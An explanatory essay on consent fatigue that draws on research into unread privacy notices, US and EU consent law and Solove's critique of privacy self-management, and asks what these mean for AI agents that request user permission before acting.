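# Consent fatigue and AI agents that ask for permission: what the failure of privacy notices teaches

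## Privacy notices, consent and permission prompts

Consent fatigue is the tendency to give each request for consent less attention as the requests multiply. The term is familiar from privacy law, which for decades has relied on telling people what organisations will do with their data and treating their clicks, or their silence, as agreement. Hardly anyone reads the notices, and the legal scholar Daniel Solove has argued that better ones would not fix the system. Makers of AI agents, software that can send mail, run commands or spend money on a user's behalf, now face a similar problem, because many agents ask for permission before they act, often many times a day. Will people ignore these prompts as they ignore privacy notices, and can design prevent it?

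### What consent does

Consent makes permissible what would otherwise be a wrong. A surgeon who operates without the patient's consent, for example, commits a battery. The legal philosopher Heidi Hurd called this power moral magic, saying that consent "turns a trespass into a dinner party; a battery into a handshake". *The Moral Magic of Consent* (Hurd, 1996) compares it to promising, which creates an obligation for the person who promises, whereas consent creates a right for somebody else. *Murky Consent* (Solove, 2024) applies the idea to privacy law, where a person's consent lets a company collect, use and pass on data that it might otherwise have no right to handle. The company gains this power even from sham consent if the law accepts it.

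Writers on consent mostly agree that it is valid only if the person knows what she is agreeing to, is free to refuse, and signals her agreement in some way. Philosophers usually add that she must be competent to decide, which excludes young children and people too ill to judge. Hurd notes that consent can exist as a state of mind and still lack moral force because it came from a child or from someone under duress. Solove's standard for competence is higher than most, since he also requires that people be able to weigh the costs and benefits of what they agree to. Many healthy adults would be unable to do this for data processing.

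Philosophers disagree about whether consent requires an outward signal. Hurd holds that consent is essentially a state of mind and that no outward conduct is strictly necessary. Legal Theory Lexicon (2004), an online glossary, disagrees because "I consented to the operation, but I didn't tell anyone" sounds odd, though it concedes that most jurisdictions define legal consent by the state of mind. In practice, an organisation that deals with millions of strangers has to rely on the signal because it cannot know what they are thinking. Someone who never saw a notice and did nothing has sent no signal, while someone who clicks a button without reading has sent one that may not reflect any actual consent. The two main systems of privacy law differ on whether silence is enough.

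### Notice-and-choice in the United States

US law usually treats people as having agreed to an organisation's privacy practices if the organisation posts a notice of them and people carry on doing business with it or fail to opt out. This approach, called notice-and-choice, descends from a 1973 report by the US Department of Health, Education and Welfare, *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, and from the codes that government agencies in North America and Europe wrote after it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection, found five principles common to those codes: notice, choice, access to one's own data, security and enforcement. The FTC (1999) ranked notice as the most fundamental.

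Websites began posting privacy notices voluntarily in the late 1990s, and the FTC decided to encourage them. *Privacy Online*, the FTC's report to Congress (Landesberg, Levin and colleagues, 1998), gave the reasoning. Consumers who do not know what a company does with their data cannot decide whether to hand it over, or make much use of a right to choose, inspect or complain. The web seemed to make notice and choice easy, since a company could post a disclosure on its site and a visitor could click a box. An opt-in box would let the company use the data only if the visitor agreed, while an opt-out box would let it use the data unless she objected. None of the industry guidelines that the FTC collected proposed opt-in for adults.

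Landesberg and colleagues set a demanding standard for notices, which should be prominent, easy to reach from every page that collects data, and "unavoidable and understandable". Many sites instead adopted a small link at the foot of the page. The report also raised the possibility of requiring visitors to state their preferences before entering a site, so that silence would never have to count as an answer. European cookie banners have since done roughly this, with poor results.

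In 1998, though, the visible problem was that most sites had no notice at all. For two weeks that March, 40 FTC staff members searched more than 1,400 sites. The FTC announced that in a sample of 674 sites representing US commercial sites generally, 92 percent collected personal information, 14 percent gave any notice of what they did with it, and about 2 percent had a comprehensive policy. Among the 111 most popular sites, 71 percent disclosed something. The staff checked whether sites had notices, not whether people read them, which was reasonable when so few sites had one.

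In July 1998 the FTC told a House subcommittee that new government authority would be necessary unless industry had effective self-regulation in place by the end of the year, and it offered a model law covering notice, choice, security and access. By 2000 the FTC had concluded that legislation was needed, but Congress did not enact its framework. The FTC instead used its existing power over deceptive trade practices to bring cases against companies that broke the promises in their own notices. A company could therefore do more or less what it liked with data as long as it disclosed the practice and stuck to the disclosure. Legislators wrote the same approach into statute, first for particular industries, such as banking in 1999. Solove counts about a dozen states that had passed consumer privacy laws on this model by 2023.

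### Express consent in the European Union

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes, given by a statement or a clear affirmative action. Silence therefore does not count. Consent is only one of six legal grounds for using personal data. A shop that needs an address to deliver a parcel, for example, can rely on its contract with the customer and does not need to ask for consent. An organisation that relies on consent must be able to prove that the person gave it, and the person may withdraw it later.

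The text includes versions of all the usual conditions of consent. People must know at least who is processing their data and for what purposes. Their consent is not free if they have no genuine choice or cannot refuse without detriment, and it is suspect when the other party is much more powerful, such as a public authority. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, has applied this to "cookie walls", which shut visitors out of a site unless they accept the small tracking files known as cookies. Under the Board's guidelines, summarised in SCL's *European Data Protection Board* (2020), consent given this way is not valid.

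The GDPR is strictest about how people signal consent. Silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes do not count. The EU's Court of Justice applied this rule to an online promotion whose entry form had a pre-ticked box for agreeing to cookies. The court reasoned that consent must be active, according to Mondaq's *Pre-Checked Boxes Do Not Constitute Valid Consent Under GDPR*.

These stricter consent requirements also produce many more requests, because an organisation with several purposes has to obtain a separate yes for each. The drafters partly anticipated this problem. In the preamble, which the legal site activeMind.legal reproduces, they wrote that an electronic request must be "clear, concise and not unnecessarily disruptive". The Board has since acknowledged "click fatigue" among people who face so many requests a day that they no longer read the questions. As Solove points out, the Board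 left it to the organisations requesting consent to find a remedy.

Lawmakers are now trying again with the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, it would cut the number of cookie banners, let people answer with one click and let them save their preferences in the browser. PPC Land's *EU Council drops cookie signal after Google lobbying* (2026) reported that the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, dropped the browser option from its own version in June 2026 after heavy lobbying by industry. The Parliament had not taken a position by then.

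### AI agents and their requests

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) defines an AI agent as a language model, of the kind behind chatbots, joined to ordinary software that lets it call and run other programs. This lets an agent book a flight rather than just answer a question about flights, as a chatbot would. A permission prompt is a message in which an agent asks its user to allow or refuse an action before taking it.

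Suppose a user tells an agent to book her travel to a friend's wedding. The agent asks to search her mail for the invitation, which gives the date and place, and she agrees. It finds a flight, asks to send her passport number to the airline, and then asks to charge 240 euros to her card. Without her permission, a program that read her mail would be spyware, and one that charged her card would be a tool for theft. Her consent makes these acts legitimate, which is the effect Hurd described.

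A programmer who tells an agent to fix a failing test can expect a long series of permission requests. The agent may ask to edit a file, run the tests, download a software package, run the tests again, delete a temporary folder, and upload the result to the code that the whole team shares. Nearly all of these requests are harmless, but a command to delete the wrong folder may appear in the same box, with the same two buttons, as the harmless requests before it.

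Makers could spare users the questions by setting fixed rules before release, but Michael and Roesner use a travel example to show the problem with this. A maker might block its agent from sending passport details to any website except a recognised airline's. That rule would frustrate a user who books through a small specialist service, and it would be too loose for a user who never wants the passport shared. The right rule depends on the person and the occasion, so somebody still has to find out what the person wants.

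An agent's makers can set how often it asks for permission separately from how capable it is. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay on the website of Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, makes this point using five roles a user can play, listed in order of the agent's growing independence: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a program that can only do arithmetic has a lot of autonomy if it runs unwatched in the background all day.

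Michael and Roesner tested five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026, and four of them relied on frequent permission prompts at least some of the time. Some let the user give a lasting answer, such as "always allow". Michael and Roesner see a high risk that users will start to ignore the warnings or grant too much access. They base this forecast on earlier research on privacy controls, since they tested the products themselves and did not observe other people using them.

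### Fatigue, habituation and the rubber stamp

Fatigue, habituation and rubber-stamping are different things, and the differences matter when choosing a fix. People use the words loosely, and someone watching a programmer click "allow" forty times in an afternoon might use any of the three.

Consent fatigue, which makers of coding agents call approval fatigue, occurs when people get so many requests that they pay less attention to each one. This can happen even if every request is new. Habituation is a weakening response to the same stimulus repeated without consequence. An identical banner every morning for a year could produce it, although one banner a day is too few to cause fatigue. Rubber-stamp approval is the act of saying yes to a request without judging it. Fatigue and habituation can both lead to it, but a user may also rubber-stamp the first prompt she ever sees because she is in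 a hurry or doesn't understand the command in it. Fatigue can also lead a user to refuse everything or give up on the agent.

Showing fewer prompts addresses fatigue, and varying their appearance addresses habituation, but neither does much for a user who does not understand the command.

The distinction also affects what counts as evidence. Careful and careless approvals look the same in a log. A high approval rate proves little on its own, since users should approve most requests from an agent that mostly proposes sensible steps. To find rubber-stamping, a researcher needs to look at requests that users should refuse and count how many they approve.

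Privacy notices failed in two ways. People did not read them, and the law still treated those people as having agreed, so organisations kept the legitimacy of consent without obtaining it. Permission prompts could fail in only the first way. If users click without looking, and makers, employers and courts all recognise this, the prompt has failed as a safeguard, but nobody can use it to avoid blame. It would be worse if no one read the prompt and it still shifted blame for the agent's mistakes onto the person who clicked.

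## Do people read and understand what they agree to?

A privacy notice informs people's consent only if they open it, read it, understand it and consider what they learned when they decide. Researchers have measured all four steps by tracking people as they browse or asking them to sign up to invented websites, and found that most people never open the notice.

### Opening the notice

The best evidence on whether people open agreements comes from online software shops. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 companies that sold software online. One or two shoppers in every 1,000 opened the licence agreement, the contract that governs use of the software, and most of those read only a small part of it.

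The data recorded every page that a panel of internet users visited and how long they stayed. An earlier version of the study (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2009), which covered 45,091 households and 66 companies, counted a licence as opened if the visitor spent at least one second on the page, and the rate was just as low. The people in the panel were doing their own shopping, not a task set by a researcher, which makes the figure hard to dismiss. But the figure covers only software licences, and it doesn't count people who read the licence later, while installing the program.

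The Behavioural Insights Team, in *Improving consumer comprehension* (2019), looked for similar field studies of privacy policies and found none, so the evidence on these policies comes from experiments. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2022) describe two in *Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"*. Groom and Calo gave 120 people a fake search engine with a link to its privacy policy, and nobody clicked the link. Steinfeld asked 64 people to tick a box agreeing to a linked policy, and almost 80 percent did so without opening it. People may be more likely to open a policy when a site asks them to agree to it, as Steinfeld's did, than when it only provides a link.

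The FTC's staff wanted notices to be prominent in 1998, but many sites buried them behind links. Displaying them prominently might not have led many more people to read them. Marotta-Wurgler (2012), in *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?*, used the browsing records of software shoppers and found that displaying licences more prominently made little difference to whether people read them.

### Reading it

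People who open a document often read little of it. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018) asked 543 students to sign up for NameDrop, a fictitious social network. A "quick join" button let them accept the privacy policy without seeing it, and 74 percent used the button. The others spent an average of 73 seconds on the policy, which takes an adult 29 to 32 minutes to read. No one could skip the terms of service, which take 15 to 17 minutes to read, but the students spent an average of 51 seconds on them. A few slow readers raised these averages. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch's later paper gives a median of 14 seconds for each document.

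NameDrop's terms of service contained two planted clauses. One let NameDrop share users' data with the US National Security Agency and with employers, and the other required users to hand over their first-born child as payment. Ninety-three percent of the students accepted the terms, and 98 percent missed the clauses.

Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch repeated the experiment in 2017 with 500 Americans aged 50 or over, because students might be unusually careless and older people tell pollsters that they worry more about privacy and read more policies. This time 77.6 percent skipped the privacy policy. The 112 people who opened it spent a median of 24 seconds on it, enough to read about 100 of its 7,727 words. The policy allowed NameDrop to switch on a user's camera or microphone at any time. The terms of service required each user to give up a kidney within six months, and 83.4 percent of the participants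 accepted them after a median of 32 seconds. When asked whether they had any concerns, four of the 500 participants mentioned the kidney and one mentioned the camera.

The reading times are stronger evidence than the planted clauses. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch inferred that people who didn't mention a clause had missed it. But 83 of the older participants refused the terms and only four people mentioned the kidney clause, so some refusers may have noticed it without saying so. Others may have noticed it and taken it for a joke. The participants also thought they were helping to evaluate a site before its launch and could delete their accounts afterwards, so they had little reason to be careful. None of this weakens the evidence from the timings, since nobody can read 7,727 words in 24 seconds.

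The older adults also said they had spent more than 16 minutes on the privacy policy when they joined Facebook or Instagram. This casts doubt on surveys that ask people whether they read privacy policies, and the answers to such surveys have varied widely. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch cite a 2004 survey in which about 84 percent of more than 2,000 people claimed to read them.

People now seem more willing to admit that they don't read what they agree to. In the newest large survey, which YouGov ran in January 2026 for the German internet industry association eco (2026), 8 percent of 2,234 adults said they usually read privacy policies in full, 46 percent said they read parts, and 43 percent said they normally read nothing. In the United States, Pew Research Center (2023) found that 56 percent of adults always, almost always or often click "agree" without reading. The true figures are probably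 worse, judging by the gap between 16 minutes and 24 seconds.

### What reading would cost

In *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, McDonald and Cranor estimated that the average American user would need 244 hours a year to read the policy of every website they visited, once per site, with a range of 181 to 304 hours. That is 40 minutes a day, at a time when people spent about 72 minutes a day online. They estimated that the average user visited 1,462 different sites a year. A typical policy among 75 popular websites had about 2,500 words, which takes ten minutes to read at 250 words a minute.

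They also put a price on this time, using American wages in 2008. They valued leisure at a quarter of the average wage and working time at twice the wage, because an employee's time costs her employer more than her pay. Reading the policies would have cost $3,534 a year for each person and $781 billion for the country. That is far more than the roughly $21 billion that American companies spent in 2007 on online advertising, the business that much of the data served.

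The dollar figures depend heavily on the decision to double the wage, since reading at work accounts for almost four fifths of the cost per person. The number of sites is also uncertain, because nobody had counted the sites people visit over a whole year and McDonald and Cranor had to extrapolate from weekly and monthly counts. But even half their estimate of reading time would be more than 120 hours, or three working weeks. According to *Natural Language Processing of Privacy Policies* (2025), a survey of the research, policies have since grown longer and more complex.

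Skipping a notice can therefore be a sensible decision. Economists speak of rational ignorance when finding something out costs more than the knowledge is worth. For a notice, reading pays only if

p × L > c

where p is the chance that reading changes the person's decision, L is the loss she avoids by changing it, and c is the cost of reading. Suppose a notice takes ten minutes and she values her time at $30 an hour, so that reading costs $5. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that reading will save her from a $500 loss, the expected benefit is 50 cents. She would be paying $5 for something worth 50 cents. For reading to break even, the chance would have to be 1 in 100, or the notice would have to take one minute.

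The chance p that reading a notice changes what she does can be as low as 1 in 1,000 even if many notices contain something unwelcome, because she must also understand the term and be willing to give up the service over it. If one notice in ten contains a term she would object to, she has an even chance of understanding it, and she would then give up the service one time in 50, multiplying these gives 1 in 1,000. If she has to use the service whatever the terms are, p is zero and no notice is short enough to be worth reading.

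People's own explanations fit this account fairly well. In *Blind Consent?*, Plaut and Bartlett (2011) asked 182 students about click-through agreements on websites. Among those who did not read them, nearly a third said the agreements were too long, about 30 percent said they were all the same, and almost a fifth said they had no choice but to agree. In eco's survey, 66 percent of respondents blamed the length of privacy policies and 55 percent assumed that they would have to agree anyway. Length raises c, and the other reasons lower p.

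Plaut and Bartlett then tried to change these beliefs. They had students register on an invented music site and varied a short message shown before the terms. Students spent about 62 seconds longer on the terms when the message said they differed from other sites' terms, and 24 seconds longer when it said they could change some terms for a fee. A message saying that most people read the terms had no significant effect. In the survey, students who enjoy hard thinking were no more likely to read the terms, which counts against the theory that people skip contracts out of mental laziness. Software shoppers also showed some judgment. Bakos and colleagues found that the few who opened licences did so more often when the company was small or the product was free, and so a little suspect.

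The formula explains why people skip notices, but it cannot show that they lose little by skipping them. A person who never reads notices has no good way to estimate p or L. Cofone (2026) reports a field experiment on the "privacy paradox", the gap between the concern people express about privacy and how readily they give up their data, in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*. He attributes the gap to deep uncertainty about the risks. If people are guessing at the risks, they may well skip some notices they ought to read.

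### Understanding it

Shorter notices should help if length is the main obstacle. In Plaut and Bartlett's study, half the students saw a contract closely based on the terms of Apple's iTunes store, and the other half saw a bullet-point summary of it. On a quiz where guessing would earn about 43 percent, students who saw the contract scored 57.2 percent and those who saw the summary scored 69.3 percent, nearly doubling the margin over guessing. Messages that got students to spend more time on the contract barely improved their scores.

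Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016), in *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, got a much more discouraging result. Their online survey asked people about risky sexual behaviour, supposedly to help develop treatments for sexually transmitted diseases. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate*, each respondent saw one of six versions of the same privacy policy, while a control group saw a blank screen. The versions ranged from one that followed all the standard advice on clear notices, such as plain titles, concrete examples and a readable typeface, to one that followed none of it.

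The policy was deliberately alarming. It allowed the researchers to sell people's answers and pass them to insurance companies. Even the clearest version, which stated this bluntly, had little or no effect on what people understood, what they disclosed or what rights they expected to have. Respondents were satisfied with the policy, as were those who had seen a blank screen. Ben-Shahar had already argued in print that such disclosures are useless, so he and Chilton circulated their draft before collecting data, to show that they had not fitted the analysis to the results.

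The two experiments don't necessarily conflict. Plaut and Bartlett cut a long contract down to its main provisions, whereas Ben-Shahar and Chilton varied how well a disclosure followed the drafting advice. Ben-Shahar and Chilton's respondents also wanted to get on with a survey, so they may not have looked at the disclosure closely enough for clear wording to help.

*Designing for Understanding* (Xiao, Wu and Jo, 2026) recorded the eye movements of 48 people, mainly students, as they signed up to a mock social network. Each participant saw the network's 2,000-word privacy policy as continuous text, as sections that opened on a click, or as clickable sections with one-sentence previews. Participants answered 63 percent of the questions about the policy correctly. The layout made no significant difference, but groups of about 16 people are too small to rule out a modest effect. Those who looked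 at the text for longer did somewhat better. Some of the correct answers probably came from general knowledge, since 87.5 percent of participants correctly answered the question on personalised advertising but only 27.1 percent correctly answered the one on two-factor authentication.

Ma, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) tested ways to make people understand a privacy policy in *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*. They asked 293 parents to decide whether their child could use a learning app. All of them had to scroll through the full policy, and some also got highlighting, plain-language explanations or enforced pauses. They then took a six-question quiz and needed five correct answers to pass. The best-performing design followed the policy with seven slides explaining its main terms, each shown for at least five seconds. Only 41.7 percent of the parents who got this design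 passed on the first attempt, and the improvement over plain text was not statistically significant. In three of the designs, parents who failed had to review the material and retake the quiz, and 66.4 percent of them improved their scores.

People can read a privacy notice closely and still not understand it as a lawyer would. Kugler and Strahilevitz showed 1,441 Americans passages from Facebook's policy on facial recognition and Google's on scanning email. Some people read old wording that had been judged too vague to tell users what the companies did, and others read explicit new wording. The evidence suggested that they read closely, yet both groups interpreted the policies in the same way. Many thought they had authorised practices they found highly intrusive, even when the wording they read was too vague to authorise them. They seem to have relied on what they already believed about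 such companies.

### Acting on it

Reading sometimes leads people to refuse. Thirteen of the 240 students in Plaut and Bartlett's analysis turned down the music site's terms. All 13 said they had read them, and ten had seen the short version. In interviews afterwards, they objected particularly to the site's plans to share their personal information. When students could pay to change the terms, none of them refused, and five paid to keep their data from third parties. In the NameDrop study, students who refused had also spent longer on the terms than students who accepted, but the older adults showed no such difference.

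Other readers accepted the terms anyway. Marotta-Wurgler found that shoppers who opened a software licence were equally likely to buy the product however one-sided the licence was. In the three designs where Ma and colleagues let parents agree whatever their quiz score, 97.3 percent of those who failed still agreed. By then, the parents had seen the correct answers to the questions they got wrong, so some may have understood the terms and found them acceptable.

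Defenders of notices respond to these figures by arguing that most people don't need to read. If a million people face the notice in the example above, reading it would save them $500,000 in total but cost them $5 million. One person could read it for everyone for $5. According to the informed-minority hypothesis, which Schwartz and Wilde developed in 1979, a competitive market can achieve something similar. A seller that cannot tell readers from non-readers has to offer them all the same terms. If enough readers would walk away from bad terms, the seller loses more by driving them off than it gains by exploiting everyone else, so non-readers get decent terms too. American judges have used similar reasoning to enforce contracts that buyers had not read.

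The hypothesis depends on the size of the informed minority. In Schwartz and Wilde's numerical example, a third of consumers have to be informed about prices for the market to work properly, though the share varies with the costs involved. Bakos and colleagues found that only 0.1 to 0.2 percent of consumers read the terms. They also estimated what it would cost a software company to offer one term that favours buyers, maintenance and support, and concluded that the company would do better to lose every informed customer than to offer the term. This would probably remain true even if readers were a hundred times as common. Marotta-Wurgler's result weakens the hypothesis further, since readers who buy regardless of the terms put no pressure on the seller.

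Bakos and colleagues deliberately did not conclude that licence terms must therefore be bad. Companies also care about their reputations, which a single reader with an audience can badly damage. Plaut and Bartlett recall that Facebook once changed its terms so that it could keep using material that users had deleted. Hardly anyone noticed until a consumer blog publicised the change, after which more than 38,000 users joined a protest group and the FTC began an investigation. This is probably the best version of the informed-minority argument, though public scrutiny protects users most against companies famous enough to attract a blogger's attention.

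### The case for better forms of notice

The legal scholar Ryan Calo, in *Against Notice Skepticism in Privacy (and Elsewhere)*, accepts nearly all the evidence against privacy policies. He adds that the policies may do harm, because many people take the words "privacy policy" to mean that a company has promised to protect their data. But in his view critics of notice have mostly considered only one kind, the long written policy, and its failure does not show that every way of informing people would fail. Regulators chose long written policies partly because they are easy to enforce, since an official only has to check that the company has described its practices accurately.

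Calo's main proposal is "visceral" notice, which informs people through their experience of a product rather than through words. Electric cars, for example, are dangerously quiet, and an artificial engine noise would warn pedestrians better than street signs because people understand it at once, without reading. Websites that collect information from children could have a more formal design, since studies have found that formality affects how much people disclose about themselves. Companies could also show people what is happening to their own data instead of describing in general terms what might happen. Calo imagines a hospital that lends each patient a tablet listing the information she has given and where it has gone.

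Visceral notice brings c in the formula close to zero, and we can learn little from the experiments on wording and layout about whether it would work. However, Calo's case for it rests largely on design research, and changing people's impressions of a website is easier than helping them make better decisions about their data. An engine noise warns of one obvious danger that is seconds away, but it is hard to think of a sound or colour scheme that would warn someone that a company may sell her data to an insurer next year. Better notices also would not give people more alternatives to the services they depend on, and Daniel Solove argues that even well-informed people could not manage their privacy one company at a time. Calo concedes that people disregard warnings they see too often.

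## Solove's case against privacy self-management

Daniel Solove, a law professor at George Washington University, criticises a system he calls privacy self-management. Under this system, the law gives people rights to learn what organisations do with their data, to see that data and to refuse some uses of it, then leaves them to weigh the costs and benefits of each request. He made this argument in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (Solove, 2013) and extended it in *Murky Consent* (Solove, 2024).

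Under self-management, lawmakers avoid deciding whether a use of data is good or bad and ask only whether people agreed to it. Solove traces this to the principles of 1973, which rarely specify what data organisations may collect or how they may use it. When self-management falls short, officials usually respond with more of it. In 2012, for example, the FTC and the White House were both unhappy with the existing rules, but each published a new framework that again centred on individual choice.

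Solove's objections cover cognitive and structural problems. The cognitive problems come from the way people think, so education or better design might reduce them. Even a perfectly rational person who had read everything could not overcome the structural problems, which come from the way the law sets up the decisions.

### What people know and how they judge

Many people hold false beliefs about privacy. Solove cites a 2005 survey by Joseph Turow and colleagues in which 64 percent of respondents did not know that a supermarket may sell information about what they buy. Three quarters held the misconception Calo noted, that a website with a privacy policy could not pass their information to other companies, and so had little reason to open the policy.

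People who do know the facts may still judge them badly. They overrate familiar dangers, prefer benefits they can have now, and answer differently depending on how someone presents the options. They also disclose more when they feel in control, whether or not they are. This is a problem for self-management, because a page of privacy settings might encourage people to reveal more than they would without it.

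*Murky Consent* gives an example of a skewed choice. An online shop offers a customer 10 percent off if she lets it track what she looks at. The discount is certain and immediate. Any harm would come later, and she can't say what it would be. She isn't planning to buy anything embarrassing today, so she accepts within seconds, without thinking about what she might look at next year.

Someone who has read and understood a policy still needs enough expertise to assess it and must judge it without bias. Solove compares this person to the man in Kafka's parable *Before the Law*, who faces a series of doorkeepers, each more powerful than the last.

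### Too many organisations

Self-management might work with a handful of companies, but the average American in 2011 visited about a hundred websites a month and also dealt with banks, insurers and utilities. Solove compares this to a student who can't finish the evening's reading because five or six teachers have each assigned a reasonable amount. Even if every company wrote a fair and readable notice, people would still have too many to read.

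Shorter notices would ease the problem of scale more than Solove allows. McDonald and Cranor's average user visited 1,462 sites in a year. At one minute per notice, reading them all would take about 24 hours, or four minutes a day, which is tedious but possible. The scale argument therefore depends heavily on Solove's other observation, that many organisations hold data about people who have never heard of them. People cannot read the notice of a data broker they do not know exists, or refuse a request it never makes.

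### Harm from combined data

Solove's next objection concerns what he calls the aggregation effect. Someone can combine harmless facts that a person revealed at different times and infer another that she would have kept private. Suppose a woman lets a supermarket record her purchases, a fitness app log her sleep and a map service store her journeys. An analyst with all three records might notice that she has stopped buying wine, sleeps badly and visits the same clinic every month, and guess that she is pregnant, which she never agreed to reveal.

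Combining data can also identify people in records that don't name them. In 2006, the internet company AOL released a set of supposedly anonymous search records, and a reporter identified one of the searchers from her searches. Privacy laws that protect only data identifying a person are hard to apply because whether a record identifies someone depends on what other records are available.

To show how badly this damages individual judgment, Solove imagines someone who gives away 50,000 pieces of data over ten years without harm. The 50,001st is just as innocuous, but a new algorithm combines it with the others to reveal a 50,002nd fact that hurts her. She could not have weighed this risk when she gave up most of the data, because the algorithm did not exist yet. Solove concedes that the new fact might instead help her, for example by showing that she is at risk of a deadly infection. But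 he argues that she could not have known which it would be, however many notices she read.

### Costs that nobody can assess in advance

Even without aggregation, the harms of giving up data are hard to add up. Solove compares most privacy violations to bee stings. One is trivial, but a hundred or a thousand can kill. If one shop passes on a customer's email address, she gets a few unwanted messages, but if hundreds of companies pass on her address, habits and income, she may become an easy target for fraud. Under self-management, she has to decide whether to risk each small harm separately, usually years before the last one occurs.

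The legal scholar Ignacio Cofone asks how ordinary people could foresee these harms when judges struggle to recognise them even after they happen. A discussion of his work on the legal blog Balkinization (2024) gives the example of TransUnion, a credit agency that wrongly labelled thousands of people as potential terrorists in their credit reports. The US Supreme Court dismissed many of their claims.

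People making their own privacy decisions also leave out the effects on others. Privacy benefits society by letting people read and explore ideas without being watched, but medical researchers need data from many people to find better treatments. Individual choices could therefore produce too little privacy or too much. Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) note in *From Clicks to Consensus* that users' data is often interlinked. For example, a man who uploads his contact list to an app gives away his friends' phone numbers. Kyi, Gölz and colleagues argue for exploring collective consent, in which assemblies would help govern data.

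### The consent dilemma

If people can't manage their own privacy, the law could decide for them, but Solove objects that such paternalism "even more directly denies people the freedom to make consensual choices about their data". This is the consent dilemma, because leaving those choices to people doesn't give them real control either.

Solove illustrates the second half with a woman who has bulimia and wants to write publicly about her illness. Future employers may reject her because of it, but she finds the writing cathartic, wants to help others with the illness, and might build a career as an author and campaigner. A law that stopped her would restrict her autonomy in the name of protecting it. Other people like personalised advertising and want companies to track them, and many websites fund free content with the data they collect. Solove does not think these people are foolish, since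 it isn't clear that the harm to them outweighs the benefit.

Solove also points out that adults may legally smoke, play American football and work in coal mines. The law normally overrides consent only when the harm clearly outweighs the benefit, and nobody has shown this for most uses of data. The dilemma is therefore hardest to resolve for uses whose effects are mixed or unknown, because a ban on a plainly harmful use is as easy to defend as any other safety rule.

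### The remedies of 2013

Solove wanted to keep self-management because some people care a great deal about who sees their social media profiles, and they should be able to decide. He proposed four changes to the current approach.

One of Solove's proposals was a more coherent legal approach to consent that takes account of how people actually decide. He saw promise in nudges, which steer people towards an option without removing the others. He also argued that the law should expect people to manage their privacy only some of the time. People buy milk and cars without becoming experts in either, because they trust that the products are reasonably safe. People might also set their privacy preferences once for all organisations, although Solove doubted that one set of choices would suit every organisation.

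Solove wanted lawmakers to focus more on how organisations later use data and less on the moment they collect it. When someone proposes a new use, an agency might ban it, limit it, require fresh consent, or allow it with or without a right to withdraw. Finally, he wanted basic rules on what organisations may do with data. A few would be outright bans, but most would apply unless the parties agree otherwise, like the rules of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model for American commercial law.

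### Why express consent fails too

By 2013 Solove had given up his early hope that requiring people to opt in would fix consent. Companies can get high rates of agreement by refusing service to anyone who doesn't agree. Apple's iTunes agreement ran to more than 50 screens on an iPhone, and anyone who wanted apps had to accept it. *Murky Consent* develops this doubt into a full critique of the European approach, which Solove considers far better than notice-and-choice but still unworkable.

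Clicking "accept" doesn't prove that a visitor understood the privacy notice. Websites could easily record whether she opened it and how long she stayed, but the law doesn't require them to. A site could disable the accept button until she had time to read the notice, but few people would put up with a wait of 15 to 30 minutes, and those who did could spend it doing something else. The GDPR restricts companies' ability to demand unnecessary data in return for a service, but Solove argues that companies can make the data seem necessary because they design the transactions.

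Express consent may leave people worse off in one respect. A company that infers agreement from silence knows that its position is doubtful and may be cautious, whereas a company with recorded consent may feel entitled to use the data more aggressively. Solove considers this effect likely but does not measure it. He concludes that the law should treat most privacy consent as "murky", giving companies only a weak and conditional permission.

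Notices are also hard to word, because the GDPR requires them to be concise and plain while consent must be informed. The European Data Protection Board's list of the minimum a person must be told covers only who is processing the data and why, the kind of data, the right to withdraw consent and any automated decisions. A person could know all of this and still not know how likely the processing is to harm her. A short notice might promise "reasonable" security, but to judge that promise she would need to know how the company encrypts its data, trains its staff and checks its suppliers. Including these details would overwhelm her, but the notice is misleading without them.

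Solove, who has studied privacy for more than 25 years, says he cannot confidently decide whether to install a smart doorbell or share his location with many apps. He would need to question the company's privacy officer and engineers, read its contracts with other firms, and examine its algorithms and the data used to train them. Few people investigate a car this thoroughly before buying it, but they can manage with less because safety regulators have already done much of the checking.

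The number of requests makes these problems worse, since thousands of organisations may handle one person's data. The policies of the 20 most-used apps in 2018 averaged 3,964 words, 58 percent more than the average McDonald and Cranor found a decade earlier. Solove concludes that, because of consent fatigue, "the more that privacy law relies on consent, the less reliable consent becomes". His evidence that attention falls comes mainly from the observations of regulators and other scholars, not from experiments with repeated requests.

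In *Defending Consent in Privacy Law*, Frischmann and Rajtmajer (2026) agree that today's consent is an illusion but think the law can repair it. They would require companies to produce reliable evidence that a person understands the important terms. They consider the cost manageable because companies already test comprehension in online training courses.

Their standard might also reduce the number of requests, since a company that had to test everyone would have a reason to ask only when the data really mattered. But fewer than half of the parents in Ma and colleagues' best-performing design passed the quiz on the first attempt, so companies would often fail to get consent. Solove worried in 2013 that making consent harder to get would block useful and harmful uses of data alike. A quiz also wouldn't solve aggregation, because even if it shows that a parent knows an app shares her child's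 location, it can't show whether she knows what someone will infer from it in five years.

### Does aggregation make consent impossible?

Solove is right that a person cannot sensibly judge the risk of each disclosure as she makes it. Uncertainty alone does not invalidate consent, since surgical patients agree to operations without knowing how they will turn out. But a surgeon can usually tell a patient how often an operation goes wrong, and nobody can give a shopper a comparable figure for sharing her purchase history.

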